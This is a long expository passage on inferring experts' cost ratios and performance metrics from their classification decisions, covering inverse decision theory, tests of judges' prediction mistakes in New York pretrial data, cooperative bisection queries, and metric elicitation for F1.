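Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for programming languages in which the operations involved are short. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a full account of someone's biases must include how strong each bias is and when it applies, and that people disagree about what counts as rational, sometimes even with their own earlier judgements. This argument is more convincing for human behaviour as a whole than for one yes-or-no decision, where "minimises expected loss with a cost ratio of 19" is a short explanation. But "weights probabilities with an exponent of 0.69 and has a cost ratio of 7.6" is hardly longer, so its extra length is a poor reason to reject it.

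Observing the person in more environments doesn't necessarily solve the problem, although it can resolve some of the ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions (about what people are likely to want or what counts as rational), which it can't get from observations alone. They point out that people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, so people must already share some such assumptions.

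IDT makes several assumptions. It assumes that the expert minimises expected loss with accurate beliefs, which fixes the planner. The reasonableness conditions exclude an expert who prefers wrong decisions to right ones. The assumption that losses depend only on Y and Ŷ excludes an expert who values following a rule for its own sake. Any error in the fixed planner becomes an error in c, which is how 7.6 becomes 19. The restricted hypothesis classes in the previous section allow for a less capable planner, but the learner still has to specify which flaws are possible.

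### Could any loss function explain the decisions?

Decisions alone can't separate an expert's beliefs from their losses, but they can sometimes show that the beliefs are inaccurate. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) looks for decisions that no loss function from a broad class could justify if the expert had accurate beliefs, whatever private information the expert had. He calls such decisions systematic prediction mistakes. His 2022 working paper of the same title contains the full theory.

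In the example of the judge, let Ŷ = 1 mean that the judge detains the defendant and Y = 1 mean that the defendant would fail to appear if released. A false positive is then an unnecessary detention. Rambachan lets some recorded characteristics, such as race or age, affect the judge's losses, so c can differ between groups. The other recorded characteristics, such as past failures to appear, and the judge's private information may affect only the judge's estimate of the risk.

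Consider defendants of the same race and age, divided into subgroups by their other characteristics. The reasoning behind Lieli and Stinchcombe's range applies to each subgroup: the share of released defendants who fail to appear is at most c, and the share of detained defendants who would have failed to appear is at least c. Therefore

highest failure rate among the released in any subgroup ≤ c ≤ lowest failure rate among the detained in any subgroup

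If the left side is larger than the right side, no value of c fits the judge's decisions. The judge must have released people from a riskier group while detaining people from a safer one. Rambachan also proves the converse. If the inequality holds, some combination of c, private information and accurate beliefs explains every decision.

The right side is unknown, because nobody sees what detained defendants would have done. If they might all have failed to appear, the right side could be 1 and the judge could never fail the test. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and Rambachan uses this to narrow the possibilities.

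Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each get 100 defendants from the same subgroup. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear. Even if the other 10 would all have failed to appear, the total would be 28. Because defendants are assigned randomly, the strict judge's 100 should also include at most about 28 who would fail to appear if released. The strict judge releases 60, of whom 9 fail to appear, so at most about 19 of the 40 detained defendants, or 47.5 percent, would have done so. Now suppose the strict judge also releases some defendants from a riskier subgroup, and 55 percent of them fail to appear. Those releases require a c of at least 0.55, but the detentions in the first subgroup require a c of at most about 0.475, so no single c explains both. This test is valid even if the two judges have different losses and different private information.

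Besides random assignment, the test needs an assumption about which recorded characteristics can affect the judge's losses. If all of them could, each subgroup could have its own c, and almost any pattern of decisions would pass. Rambachan therefore repeats the test under different assumptions.

A judge can also pass the test with badly wrong beliefs. A judge who doubles everyone's odds of failing to appear still ranks defendants correctly, and so makes the same decisions as a judge with accurate beliefs and a lower c. The same is true of a judge who weights probabilities as in prospect theory. The test detects beliefs that are wrong about some defendants relative to others, but it can't distinguish a cost ratio of 19 from one of 7.6.

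### Judges in New York

Rambachan applied the test to New York City judges, using arrests from November 2008 to November 2013. He focused on the 25 judges with the most cases, who heard 243,118 cases and released 73.6 percent of the defendants. The recorded characteristics defined 134,062 possible subgroups with about four cases each, far too few to compare. He therefore trained a model on defendants whom other judges had released and used it to sort defendants into ten groups by predicted risk. To narrow the range of what detained defendants might have done if released, he compared each judge with groups of judges who were more or less lenient.

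| Characteristics that may affect the judge's losses | Judges who fail the test | Judges who fail after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The correction limits the chance of wrongly failing even one judge to 5 percent. Rambachan's headline result is that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. This is the lowest of the corrected figures and corresponds to 5 of the 25 judges. The true share may be higher, because a judge who passes may still be making mistakes.

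These mistakes seem large. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, calculated the smallest share of each judge's decisions that must involve mistakes. Among judges who failed the uncorrected test, the median was 31 percent when race and age could affect the losses. For the median judge, the mistakes were as bad as an increase of about 10 percentage points in the share of released defendants who fail to appear.

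Since c is the same for all defendants of the same race and age, differences in how a judge treats them must come from beliefs. Rambachan can therefore compare the spread in a judge's beliefs to the spread in the true risks. Suppose two groups have true risks of 80 and 20 percent, but the judge acts as if they were 67 and 33 percent. The true odds differ by a factor of 16, but the odds the judge acts on differ by a factor of only 4. Wherever the estimates were precise enough to show a direction, judges underreacted to risk in this way. The largest violations all involved defendants in the two lowest or two highest tenths of predicted risk. When Rambachan and Ludwig tested only the defendants in between, every judge passed.

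Judges also seem to know useful things that the records leave out. Rambachan compared their decisions with an algorithm's, scoring each set of decisions by its worst plausible result because no one knows how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Letting the algorithm replace the judges who failed the test, but only in cases at the extremes of predicted risk, never made results worse and improved them by up to 20 percent. When the algorithm decided all of those judges' cases, results were up to 25 percent worse for some ways of weighing detention against failure to appear.

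The weakest point is the assumption about what may affect the losses. A defendant with small children may be more likely to miss a court date, and a judge may also think it worse to detain a parent. If the children aren't in the records, the test could count deliberate leniency as a prediction mistake. Rambachan and Ludwig accept that they are testing their assumption about losses and the accuracy of the judges' beliefs together, so a failed test could be due to either.

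Judges might care about new crimes as well as missed court dates. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted either one as a bad outcome, at least 64 percent of the judges still failed. The results may not apply to New York today, because the state substantially changed its bail rules in 2019.

### What extra data would separate beliefs from losses?

Random assignment helps with the missing outcomes, but it doesn't show what the judge believes. The obvious remedy is to ask, as Yamin and colleagues did with language models. School choice researchers also ask families about their beliefs, since a family may leave a school off its list because it dislikes the school or because it expects to be rejected. According to *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a review of that research, researchers can't use choices to separate differences in preferences from differences in strategic sophistication without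 additional structure. Surveys have found systematic errors in what families believe about their chances of admission. But asking for probabilities helps only if people act on the probabilities they state.

Bets can reveal beliefs without relying on stated probabilities. Suppose a doctor can choose between a prize if a patient turns out to be having a heart attack and the same prize with a known probability t. The doctor bets on the patient if they believe the risk is above t, whatever the prize is worth, because both bets offer the same prize. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) proves that choices of this general kind, together with choices between options whose payoffs don't depend on the uncertain event, identify both a person's utilities and the distribution of their private beliefs. Probability weighting doesn't affect the choice of bet, as long as the doctor weights known and estimated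 probabilities in the same way. But the learner still needs to know the weighting to infer c from the doctor's belief. A doctor who correctly believes that the risk at the switch is 5 percent could have a ratio of 19 or 7.6, depending on the weighting.

Identifiability in principle may also help little in practice. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, simulated an agent whose beliefs and utilities were both unknown. Choices between gambles with unknown probabilities barely distinguished the beliefs from the utilities. Including some choices with known probabilities made the utilities identifiable, but with the total number of choices held fixed, it reduced the uncertainty about them by less than 1 percent. Better-chosen gambles might reduce it further.

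If researchers already know what someone wants, they can infer the person's beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server wants only to win the game. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer how players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances of winning. In medicine, the learner can't assume the objective, because IDT is used to infer how bad one error is relative to the other.

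Another approach is to estimate preferences and flaws together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates both for language models playing three games in which self-interest conflicts with other goals. The method allows for flaws such as limited planning, discounting of the future and random slips. A model fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others, which suggests that it captured something stable. But the researchers had to decide in advance which flaws to include and assume how the other player would behave.

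Varying the quality of the expert's information can help in some tasks. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) considers people who respond on a continuous scale, for example by estimating where a target is. People rely more on their prior expectations when the target is faint, so changing its contrast can separate those expectations from the losses they assign to different errors. In a simulation, 45 trials at each of two levels of uncertainty separated the two better than 90 trials at one level.

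This method doesn't work for a doctor who makes yes-or-no decisions from a test. In the example of the two clinics, the doctor's cut-off for the test result depended only on the cost ratio multiplied by the odds of illness before the test. A doctor who believes these odds are twice their true value therefore has the same cut-off as one who has accurate beliefs and twice the cost ratio. This holds for a test of any quality, so changing the test's quality can't distinguish the two doctors. Telling them the true prevalence can, if they believe it, because the first doctor's cut-off would then double while the second doctor's would stay the same.

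## Can the learner do better by choosing the examples?

A learner who has to wait for patients to arrive learns little from most of the doctor's decisions, because most patients have a q far from the threshold. Choosing the cases lets the learner focus on the informative ones.

Robertson and colleagues develop this idea into a game called cooperative inverse decision theory (CIDT). In each round, the learner shows the expert a case with any q it chooses, and the expert classifies it. At the end, both players receive the same payoff, −|ĉ − c|, where ĉ is the learner's estimate of the expert's threshold c. Both therefore do best when ĉ equals c, but only the expert knows c. The payoff doesn't depend on how many patients have a q between ĉ and c, so it doesn't favour estimates that happen to work well in one clinic.

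### Does the expert need to teach?

CIDT is a special case of a game between a human and a robot that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues defined in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The robot is scored by the human's reward function but doesn't know that function at first. The paper shows that the human can do better by teaching the robot than by acting as if it weren't there.

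In one example, a person makes two office supplies, and a robot then makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips. A robot that took this as a strong preference for paperclips would make 90 more, worth 46.8, when 50 of each would be worth 50. The person should therefore make one paperclip and one staple, which are worth 0.04 less than two paperclips but show the robot that the person values the two kinds about equally. This works only if the robot understands the signal.

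The doctor in CIDT has no reason to do anything similar, at least if the doctor never errs. Robertson and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.1) that if the learner initially considers every c between 0 and 1 equally likely, it is optimal for the doctor to classify each case honestly and for the learner to always show a case at the median of its current belief about c. Even a secret code wouldn't help, because n yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities, and honest answers to these cases already divide the scale into 2ⁿ equal parts. The doctor behaves as in ordinary IDT, so the whole gain comes from the learner choosing the cases.

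### Finding c in six questions

Suppose the doctor has c = 0.1. The learner starts with a uniform belief about c and first chooses a case with q = 0.5, the median. The doctor treats, so the learner rules out every c above 0.5. The new median is 0.25, so the learner next chooses a case with q = 0.25.

| Query | q shown | Doctor's decision | Remaining range for c | Remaining range for the cost ratio |
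|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | treated | 0 to 0.5 | at least 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | treated | 0 to 0.25 | at least 3 |
| 3 | 0.125 | treated | 0 to 0.125 | at least 7 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | not treated | 0.0625 to 0.125 | 7 to 15 |
| 5 | 0.0938 | not treated | 0.0938 to 0.125 | 7 to 9.7 |
| 6 | 0.1094 | treated | 0.0938 to 0.1094 | 8.1 to 9.7 |

The middle of the last range is about 0.102, which can't be wrong by more than 0.008. For an error of at most 0.01, the passive bound requires 369 decisions with p_c = 1 and 95 percent confidence. This comparison is a little unfair to the passive learner, because the bound covers any estimate that fits the decisions. A passive learner who always took the middle of the remaining range would need about 150. But the difference grows with the required precision. For an error of at most 0.001, bisection needs three more queries, while both passive figures go up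 tenfold.

The median is the best choice because it leaves the shortest range on average. If the learner splits the range so that a share t lies below the case, the expected share left after the answer is t² + (1 − t)². This is 0.5 when t is 0.5 and 0.82 when t is 0.1.

Six queries can leave the cost ratio very uncertain if c is very small. A doctor with c = 0.01 would treat all six patients, so the learner would know only that c is at most about 0.016 and the ratio is at least about 63. Theorem 4.1 concerns error in c rather than in the ratio, so a learner who cares about the ratio should begin with lower-risk cases.

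### What if an answer is wrong?

Plain bisection can't recover from a mistake by the doctor. If the doctor accidentally fails to treat the first patient, the learner rules out every c below 0.5 and never asks about a low-risk patient. The doctor treats everyone the learner shows after that, so the estimate settles just above 0.5 and the learner concludes that this doctor considers the two errors about equally bad.

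Probabilistic bisection, which Horstein devised in 1963 for a problem in communications, uses each answer as evidence instead of proof. Suppose the learner expects 75 percent of answers to be right. When the doctor treats a patient, the learner multiplies its belief in every c below that patient's q by 1.5 and its belief in every c above it by 0.5. When the doctor doesn't treat, the learner does the reverse. It then asks about a patient whose q is at the new median. If the doctor accidentally doesn't treat a patient at 0.5, the median rises to 0.67, but two correct answers bring it down to 0.44.

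If the expert is equally likely to slip on every case, the error still shrinks geometrically, but more slowly than with perfect answers. A perfect answer at the median gives the learner one bit of information, while an answer that is right 75 percent of the time gives about 0.19 bits. So the learner needs about 32 of these answers to reduce its uncertainty as much, on average, as six perfect ones.

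### An expert whose threshold varies

Real experts may waver on doubtful cases and decide clear ones consistently. Robertson and colleagues cover many kinds of inconsistency with the single assumption that the share of patients the expert treats never falls as q rises. Lemma 4.3 shows that any such expert behaves exactly like someone who draws a new threshold at random for each case. The chance that this threshold is at or below q equals the share of patients with that q whom the expert treats.

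A doctor with c = 0.1 who gives the wrong answer 25 percent of the time treats a quarter of the patients with q below 0.1 and three quarters of those with q above it. A doctor whose threshold was 0.1 half the time, 0 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time would behave the same way. The threshold also varies if each answer comes from a random member of a panel, such as three doctors with thresholds of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. The median threshold is 0.1 in both cases, so the learner can look for the q at which the share of "treat" answers passes one half.

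The lemma describes behaviour but not its cause. The learner can't tell from the shares alone whether one doctor wavers or several disagree, although the median means something different in each case. With several doctors, it is the middle doctor's threshold, and the others may strongly disagree with it.

The lemma also does not cover every flawed doctor. The doctor who ignored the heart trace and read only the blood test treated patients with a q of 0.10 but not those with a q of 0.20, which breaks the assumption. The doctor who ignored the blood test satisfies it, but bisection would still give the wrong answer, because that doctor had c = 0.3 but switched decisions somewhere between 0.10 and 0.20 on the true scale of risk. Choosing cases well would only lead the learner to the wrong range sooner.

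For experts like these, Robertson and colleagues assume that the expert can steer the learner to the right value by giving answers that differ from their ordinary decisions. The doctor with c = 0.3 would have to say "don't treat" for hypothetical patients with a q of 0.20, even though they treat such patients at work. Robertson and colleagues measure the gap between demonstrating and deciding by the range of cases on which the two sets of answers differ. A doctor who doesn't know they are overlooking something can't make this correction. The assumption isn't needed for experts who err at random or for panels, where the median answer is already the one the learner wants.

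### Taking a vote on each case

When the reliability of the answers is unknown, the learner can ask about several patients with nearly the same q and use the majority answer. On a panel, majority voting also gives the doctors no reason to misreport, because a doctor who votes against their own judgement can only move the panel's median threshold away from their own.

The learner decides when to stop a vote with a rule that Robertson and colleagues take from Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*. It keeps a running lead, adding 1 for each "treat" and subtracting 1 for each "don't treat". After m answers, it stops if the lead in either direction is at least

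√(2m·[log(m + 1) − log γ])

where γ/2 is the largest acceptable chance of picking the wrong side. The required lead grows more slowly than m, so any real majority eventually reaches it.

Suppose a large panel has thresholds spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.15, so that the median is 0.10. With γ = 0.1, the expected lead reaches the required size after roughly this many answers:

| q of the cases shown | Share of the panel that treats | Answers needed |
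|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 100% | 10 |
| 0.12 | 70% | 85 |
| 0.11 | 60% | 420 |
| 0.105 | 55% | 2,000 |

Bisection moves quickly towards the median, but each step makes the next vote more evenly split. Frazier and colleagues prove that the distance to the target shrinks geometrically with the number of different values of q the learner tries, but not with the total number of answers. They acknowledge that more efficient stopping rules exist, but any rule needs many answers when the panel is almost evenly split.

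Theorem 4.5 in Robertson and colleagues shows how fast the error falls when the learner estimates the threshold by averaging all the values of q it has tried. The average gives more weight to values that needed long votes, since these are probably close to the threshold. If the majority's margin shrinks no faster than the distance to the threshold raised to a power k greater than 1, then after T answers in total the error falls faster than 1/T^δ for any δ below 1/(2k). Even when k is close to 1, halving the error takes about four times as many answers.

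The exponential advantage therefore depends on the kind of inconsistency. It remains when a doctor errs at random on 25 percent of all cases, because the doctor is then as reliable near the threshold as elsewhere. It also remains in the panel of three, where the majority decision changes abruptly at 0.1. It disappears when agreement declines gradually near the threshold, as in the large panel. The Boltzmann model predicts the same gradual change for a single doctor.

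### Tests on simulated experts

Robertson and colleagues compared CIDT with passive IDT on artificial data, using three kinds of simulated expert. One gave the wrong answer 25 percent of the time. Another represented a panel and drew a new threshold for every case. The third misjudged the risks because it gave the features slightly wrong weights. Over 30 runs of 30 answers each, CIDT on average approached the right threshold faster than IDT for every kind of expert. In a separate test, CIDT recovered the approximate shape of the whole distribution of thresholds, using 30 answers for each point on the curve.

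The third expert's flaw was mild. According to the paper's appendix, no weight was wrong by more than 20 percent, which is a much smaller mistake than ignoring a test. (The appendix and the main text describe the simulated cases differently, so it isn't entirely clear which set-up produced the results.)

The other experiment used the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which has 569 cases with 30 features each. The simulated experts used 15 or 25 randomly selected features, or all 30. The table shows the average error in c over 30 runs.

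| Features the expert used | IDT, 15 answers | IDT, 30 answers | CIDT, 15 answers | CIDT, 30 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.176 | 0.174 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| 25 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| 30 | 0.194 | 0.195 | 0.048 | 0.047 |

With 15 answers, CIDT's error was between a quarter and just over a third of IDT's. That is a useful improvement, but an error of 0.048 is still large for a doctor with c = 0.1, because it allows cost ratios from about 6 to 18.

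The table measures how closely each method agreed with IDT's own estimate from the entire training set, which Robertson and colleagues used as the correct value. It doesn't show how close either method came to the experts' true thresholds. In theory, doubling the number of decisions should roughly halve the passive baseline's error when the expert is optimal, but the error hardly changed, possibly because few cases in the data have a q near the threshold. If so, a wide range of thresholds would fit the decisions, and the reference value would be partly arbitrary too.

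CIDT also stopped improving in two of the three rows. With perfect answers and a case available at every q, 15 queries would bring the error below 0.0001. But the error was nearly 0.05 even for the expert that used all 30 features, so limits in the data or in the estimates of q seem a more likely cause than the expert's flaws.

None of these experiments involved people, which Robertson and colleagues list as the main limitation of their work. The closest evidence from people comes from other kinds of adaptive questioning. *Active Inference with People* (2026) describes a system that chose questions in real time for 200 online participants and needed an average of 9.9 questions per person. It warns that people tested later probably get more accurate results, because the system has learned more by then. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) asked online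 workers which COVID-19 patients should have priority. Most of them differed in their preferences, which is a reason to estimate each person's threshold separately instead of using a panel's median. Neither study estimated a loss parameter from classifications.

### Finding cases near the threshold

Bisection needs a case with roughly the right q at every step. If every patient has a q below 0.1 or above 0.9, and the expert's threshold lies between those values, the learner quickly narrows the threshold to that gap but can't locate it more precisely.

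Even where suitable cases exist, they may be rare. Suppose the learner wants a patient whose q is within 0.005 of 0.10, and the density of patients there is 0.05. Then only one patient in 2,000 qualifies. The doctor has to judge just a few cases, but the learner may have to search thousands of records to find them. Choosing cases therefore saves the doctor's time without reducing the need for data, which is worthwhile if the hospital already has the records.

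The learner also needs an accurate estimate of q to recognise a suitable case. Errors in that estimate distort the inferred c in passive IDT too, but an active learner can focus its checks on the few values of q that matter.

Researchers can also write the cases themselves. *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza* used written descriptions of patients to estimate the risk of influenza at which clinicians would test or treat. They started treating at a risk of 62.8 percent before they saw a home test result and 59.4 percent afterward. The second figure used the clinicians' own estimates of the risk, which avoids the problem of not knowing what they believed if those estimates are sincere. But clinicians may decide differently about a written case than about a real patient.

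Showing the expert a run of borderline cases could change the expert's behaviour, as the mix of feedback images did in the field experiment by Epping and colleagues. A doctor who sees many borderline patients in a row might start to expect a different mix of patients, and the learner would wrongly infer a different c from the resulting decisions.

### Easy questions or informative ones?

Bisection selects cases that are increasingly hard to decide. At q = c, treating and not treating have the same expected loss, so the doctor has no reason to prefer either. Laidlaw and Russell found that uncertain decisions are informative, and they contrast this with research on active preference learning that favours easy questions.

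*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) studies robots that learn what people want by showing them two movements and asking which is better. If a robot thinks the ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, one popular method would have it ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better. A reliable answer would halve the possibilities, but nobody could answer reliably. The paper proves that this method would rate a choice between two identical movements as highly as any other question.

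They instead choose the question with the highest expected information gain, which is

(the robot's uncertainty about the answer) − (the person's own expected uncertainty about the answer)

A good question is then one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give confidently. Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people in simulated tasks and 12 people with a real robot. Participants rated these questions as easier, and in the simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from them. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) use the same criterion in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, where a designer chooses between candidate reward functions. Selected questions did much better than random ones with simulated designers, especially later on, when random questions seldom addressed the remaining uncertainty.

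By this criterion, easy questions and informative questions conflict only late in the process. Suppose the doctor follows the Boltzmann model with β = 50. At first, the learner has no idea what c is, and a patient with a q of 0.5 is an easy case for most possible values of c. The expected gain is about 0.9 bits, almost as much as from a perfect expert. Once the learner has narrowed c to between 0.09 and 0.11, a patient with a q of 0.10 is a hard case for any c in that range, and the expected gain falls to about 0.015 bits. A patient with a q of 0.30 would be easy, but the learner already knows what the doctor will do.

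A robot that is learning how someone weighs several features may be able to test what it doesn't know with two clearly different movements. In IDT, there is only one number to learn, and only cases close to the threshold can test it. Other kinds of question don't necessarily help. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, asked people to rank items or pick out examples as well as label them, and reduced learning time by more than 57 percent in a word-sentiment task. But if a doctor ranked patients by how strongly the doctor favoured treating them, the order would be the same for every c.

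The learner can at least stop when further questions aren't worth asking. Bıyık and colleagues assign a cost to each question and prove that the robot should stop once no question is expected to provide enough information to justify its cost. For the doctor in this example, the learner might stop after narrowing the cost ratio to between about 8 and 10, a more precise range than most doctors could give if asked directly.

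## What if the expert's metric is not a weighted sum of errors?

The methods described so far assume that the expert minimises a weighted sum of false positives and false negatives. But the expert might instead be trying to do well on another kind of score that people use to judge classifiers.

A performance metric computes a score from a confusion matrix, which contains the shares of patients who are true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN). The share of patients who are ill is fixed, so TP and TN determine FP and FN. A linear metric multiplies each share by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Apart from a scaling factor and an added constant, it equals (1 − c)·TP + c·TN, which is highest when the weighted sum of errors is lowest.

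A ratio metric divides one weighted sum by another. The best known is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of treated patients who are ill) and recall (the share of ill patients who get treatment). Researchers often use it when one class is rare, because it gives a classifier no credit for the many easy true negatives.

F1 can disagree with a weighted sum of errors. In an earlier example, 100 of 1,000 patients were having heart attacks. One rule led to 200 needless treatments and 5 missed heart attacks, and a stricter rule led to 60 needless treatments and 25 missed heart attacks. A doctor with c = 0.1 prefers the less strict rule, but the stricter rule has the higher F1, 0.64 compared with 0.48.

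### Why the best rule is still a threshold

Each classifier is a point on a graph with TP on the horizontal axis and TN on the vertical axis. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, treating everyone gives the point (0.5, 0), treating nobody gives (0, 0.5), and treating when q is above 0.5 gives (0.375, 0.375). *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) describes the set of all achievable points. This set is convex, because a doctor who chooses between two rules at random gets a point on the line segment between the two rules' points.

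The upper edge of this set consists of threshold rules on q. Suppose the doctor will treat a fixed share of patients. Each treated patient adds q to the expected number of true positives, so treating the patients with the highest q gives the most true positives. Because the share is fixed, each extra true positive also means one fewer false positive, and so one more true negative. Any metric that rises with both TP and TN is therefore highest on the upper edge.

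The argument requires the true q, or at least a score that ranks patients in the same order. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves this for F1 and its relatives. With a poor score, the results can be much worse. On artificial data where the best possible F1 was 67.5 percent, *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) found that logistic regression reached only 56.5 percent, because it couldn't fit the shape of the true probabilities.

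A linear metric is highest when the threshold equals its c. So for every threshold t, the linear metric with c = t is highest at the point on the edge given by the rule with threshold t, and its line of equal score is tangent to the edge there.

So a doctor who maximises F1 makes the same decisions, in a given population, as some doctor who minimises a weighted sum of errors. Robertson and colleagues use this equivalence to apply IDT to a wide family of metrics. But IDT recovers only the tangent linear metric, which doesn't determine the doctor's own metric. The inferred c correctly describes how the doctor trades one error against the other at the margin in that population.

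### An expert who maximises F1

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that the best threshold for F1 is half of the best achievable F1. F1 is twice the number of ill patients treated, divided by the number of patients treated plus the number ill. Treating one more patient with risk q adds 2q to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator. In a large population, this raises F1 if 2q exceeds its current value, so the doctor should treat patients whose risk is at least half the best achievable F1.

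| Best achievable F1 | Threshold, and so the inferred c | Inferred cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 9 |

If this doctor moves from a clinic where the best F1 is 0.8 to one where it is 0.5, the doctor starts treating patients with a q of 0.30. The doctor's goal is the same, but the illness is harder to pick out at the second clinic. A learner who assumes a linear metric would instead conclude that the doctor had become twice as worried about missed illness relative to unnecessary treatment.

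The most extreme case is a test that stops working. If 1 percent of patients are ill and nothing distinguishes them, every patient has a q of 0.01. Treating everyone gives an F1 of about 0.0198. Half of that is just below 0.01, so a doctor maximising F1 treats everyone, and the learner would infer a cost ratio of at least 99. Lipton and colleagues describe a similar problem in tagging medical articles with 26,853 subject terms. If a system loses the information it needs to recognise rare terms, maximising the average F1 across terms makes it assign those terms frequently.

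Maximising F1 can't explain a c above 0.5, because F1 is at most 1 and the threshold that maximises it is therefore at most 0.5. A juror with c = 0.91, for example, can't be maximising the F1 of convictions.

Maximizing F1 is also a strange goal for a doctor, because the right decision for one patient depends on the others. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a case with a 0.1 probability of being positive. To maximize F1, the expert should label it positive if it has the highest probability in its batch, but not if it belongs to a large batch in which all the others have a probability of 0.5, because the threshold is then about one third. F1 seems more plausible as a goal for someone who tags articles and is scored on the whole batch. If a learner chose the cases for such an expert, the answers would depend on which population the expert had in mind.

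### Could several populations reveal the metric?

A doctor with a linear metric has the same c in every population, but if a doctor maximises F1, the inferred c is always half the best achievable F1, which the learner can calculate from D. The learner can therefore tell these doctors apart with data from two clinics, if the best F1 differs between the clinics and each has enough patients near the threshold.

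The learner may suspect a ratio metric without knowing which one. In that case the graph helps. Classifiers with the same score on a ratio metric lie on a straight line, and the lines for different scores, when extended, all meet at one point. For F1, the line for a score of F is

(2 − F)·TP + F·TN = F

and every such line passes through the point where TP = 0 and TN = 1. The weights in this equation also show again that c = F/2.

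In each clinic, the learner can find the doctor's point on the upper edge and draw the tangent there. If the doctor's metric is linear, the tangents from two clinics are parallel. If it is a ratio metric, the tangents cross at the common point, and that point determines how the metric ranks every pair of achievable classifiers. For most ratio metrics, the common point moves with prevalence, so the clinics must have the same prevalence. F1 is an exception because its common point doesn't depend on prevalence.

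Two clinics aren't enough to confirm that the doctor has a ratio metric, though, because any two lines cross unless they are parallel. The doctor might instead have different priorities at the second clinic or misjudge the risks there. A third clinic would test this, since its tangent should pass through the same point if the metric is a ratio.

Some metrics are indistinguishable in every population. The Jaccard index, TP/(TP + FP + FN), always rises and falls with F1, so the same decisions maximise both.

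### Asking the expert to compare classifiers

Hiranandani and colleagues propose a different method, metric elicitation. The expert sees the confusion matrices of two classifiers and says which is better. As the threshold moves from 0 to 1, the expert's score for the resulting classifier rises to a single peak and then falls, for linear metrics and for the ratio metrics they consider. The algorithm finds the peak as follows:

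1. Start with the range of thresholds from 0 to 1.
2. Divide the range into four equal parts and calculate the confusion matrices for the five thresholds at their ends.
3. Ask the expert to compare each threshold's matrix with the next one, which takes four comparisons.
4. Keep the half of the range that must contain the peak. If the middle threshold beats both of its neighbours, this is the middle half.
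5. Repeat until the range is narrower than the chosen tolerance, then take its midpoint as c.

The original version applies the same idea to the angle of the tangent instead of the threshold. With a tolerance of 0.05, the search takes five rounds, or 20 comparisons. For a tolerance of ε, the number of comparisons grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, and Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate.

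On artificial data, the method recovered the weights of eight linear metrics to within about 0.01. It did less well on real data with simulated experts. On the 569 breast cancer cases that Robertson and colleagues also used, its error exceeded 0.05 radians for 43 or 64 percent of 28 metrics, depending on how the researchers fitted the model of q. An error of 0.05 radians corresponds to an error in c of between 0.025 and 0.05. On a dataset with 19,020 cases, the error exceeded 0.05 radians for 14 or 36 percent of the metrics. A small dataset provides few distinct confusion matrices, so the search can get stuck at the nearest one available.

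To find a ratio metric, the algorithm needs a second tangent, which it gets by searching for the worst classifier as well as the best. This second search takes another 20 comparisons at the same tolerance. Each tangent leaves one unknown in the formula for the metric. The algorithm tries values for this unknown in steps of 0.01 until the formulas from the two tangents match, which requires no more answers from the expert.

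In a test with F1, where the researchers supplied the correct numerator, the true metric was TP/(0.5·TP − 0.5·TN + 0.5) and the method returned TP/(0.25·TP − 0.75·TN + 0.75). These formulas give different scores but rank every pair of classifiers in the same order, which is all that comparisons can reveal. Other results were worse. On the larger real dataset, the method returned a numerator of 0.23·TP + 0.77·TN for a metric whose true numerator was 0.8·TP + 0.2·TN. For two of the six ratio metrics tested on that dataset, the best classifier under the recovered metric was not the best under the true one.

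The search for the worst classifier may also be hard to do with people. A doctor would have to choose between rules that treat the healthiest patients and send home the sickest, and may have no stable preference between two such rules.

### How hard are the comparisons?

Bisection over cases halves the range with each classification, while metric elicitation takes four comparisons to halve it. An expert who never errs would therefore have to make 20 comparisons to reach the precision that classifying 5 patients gives.

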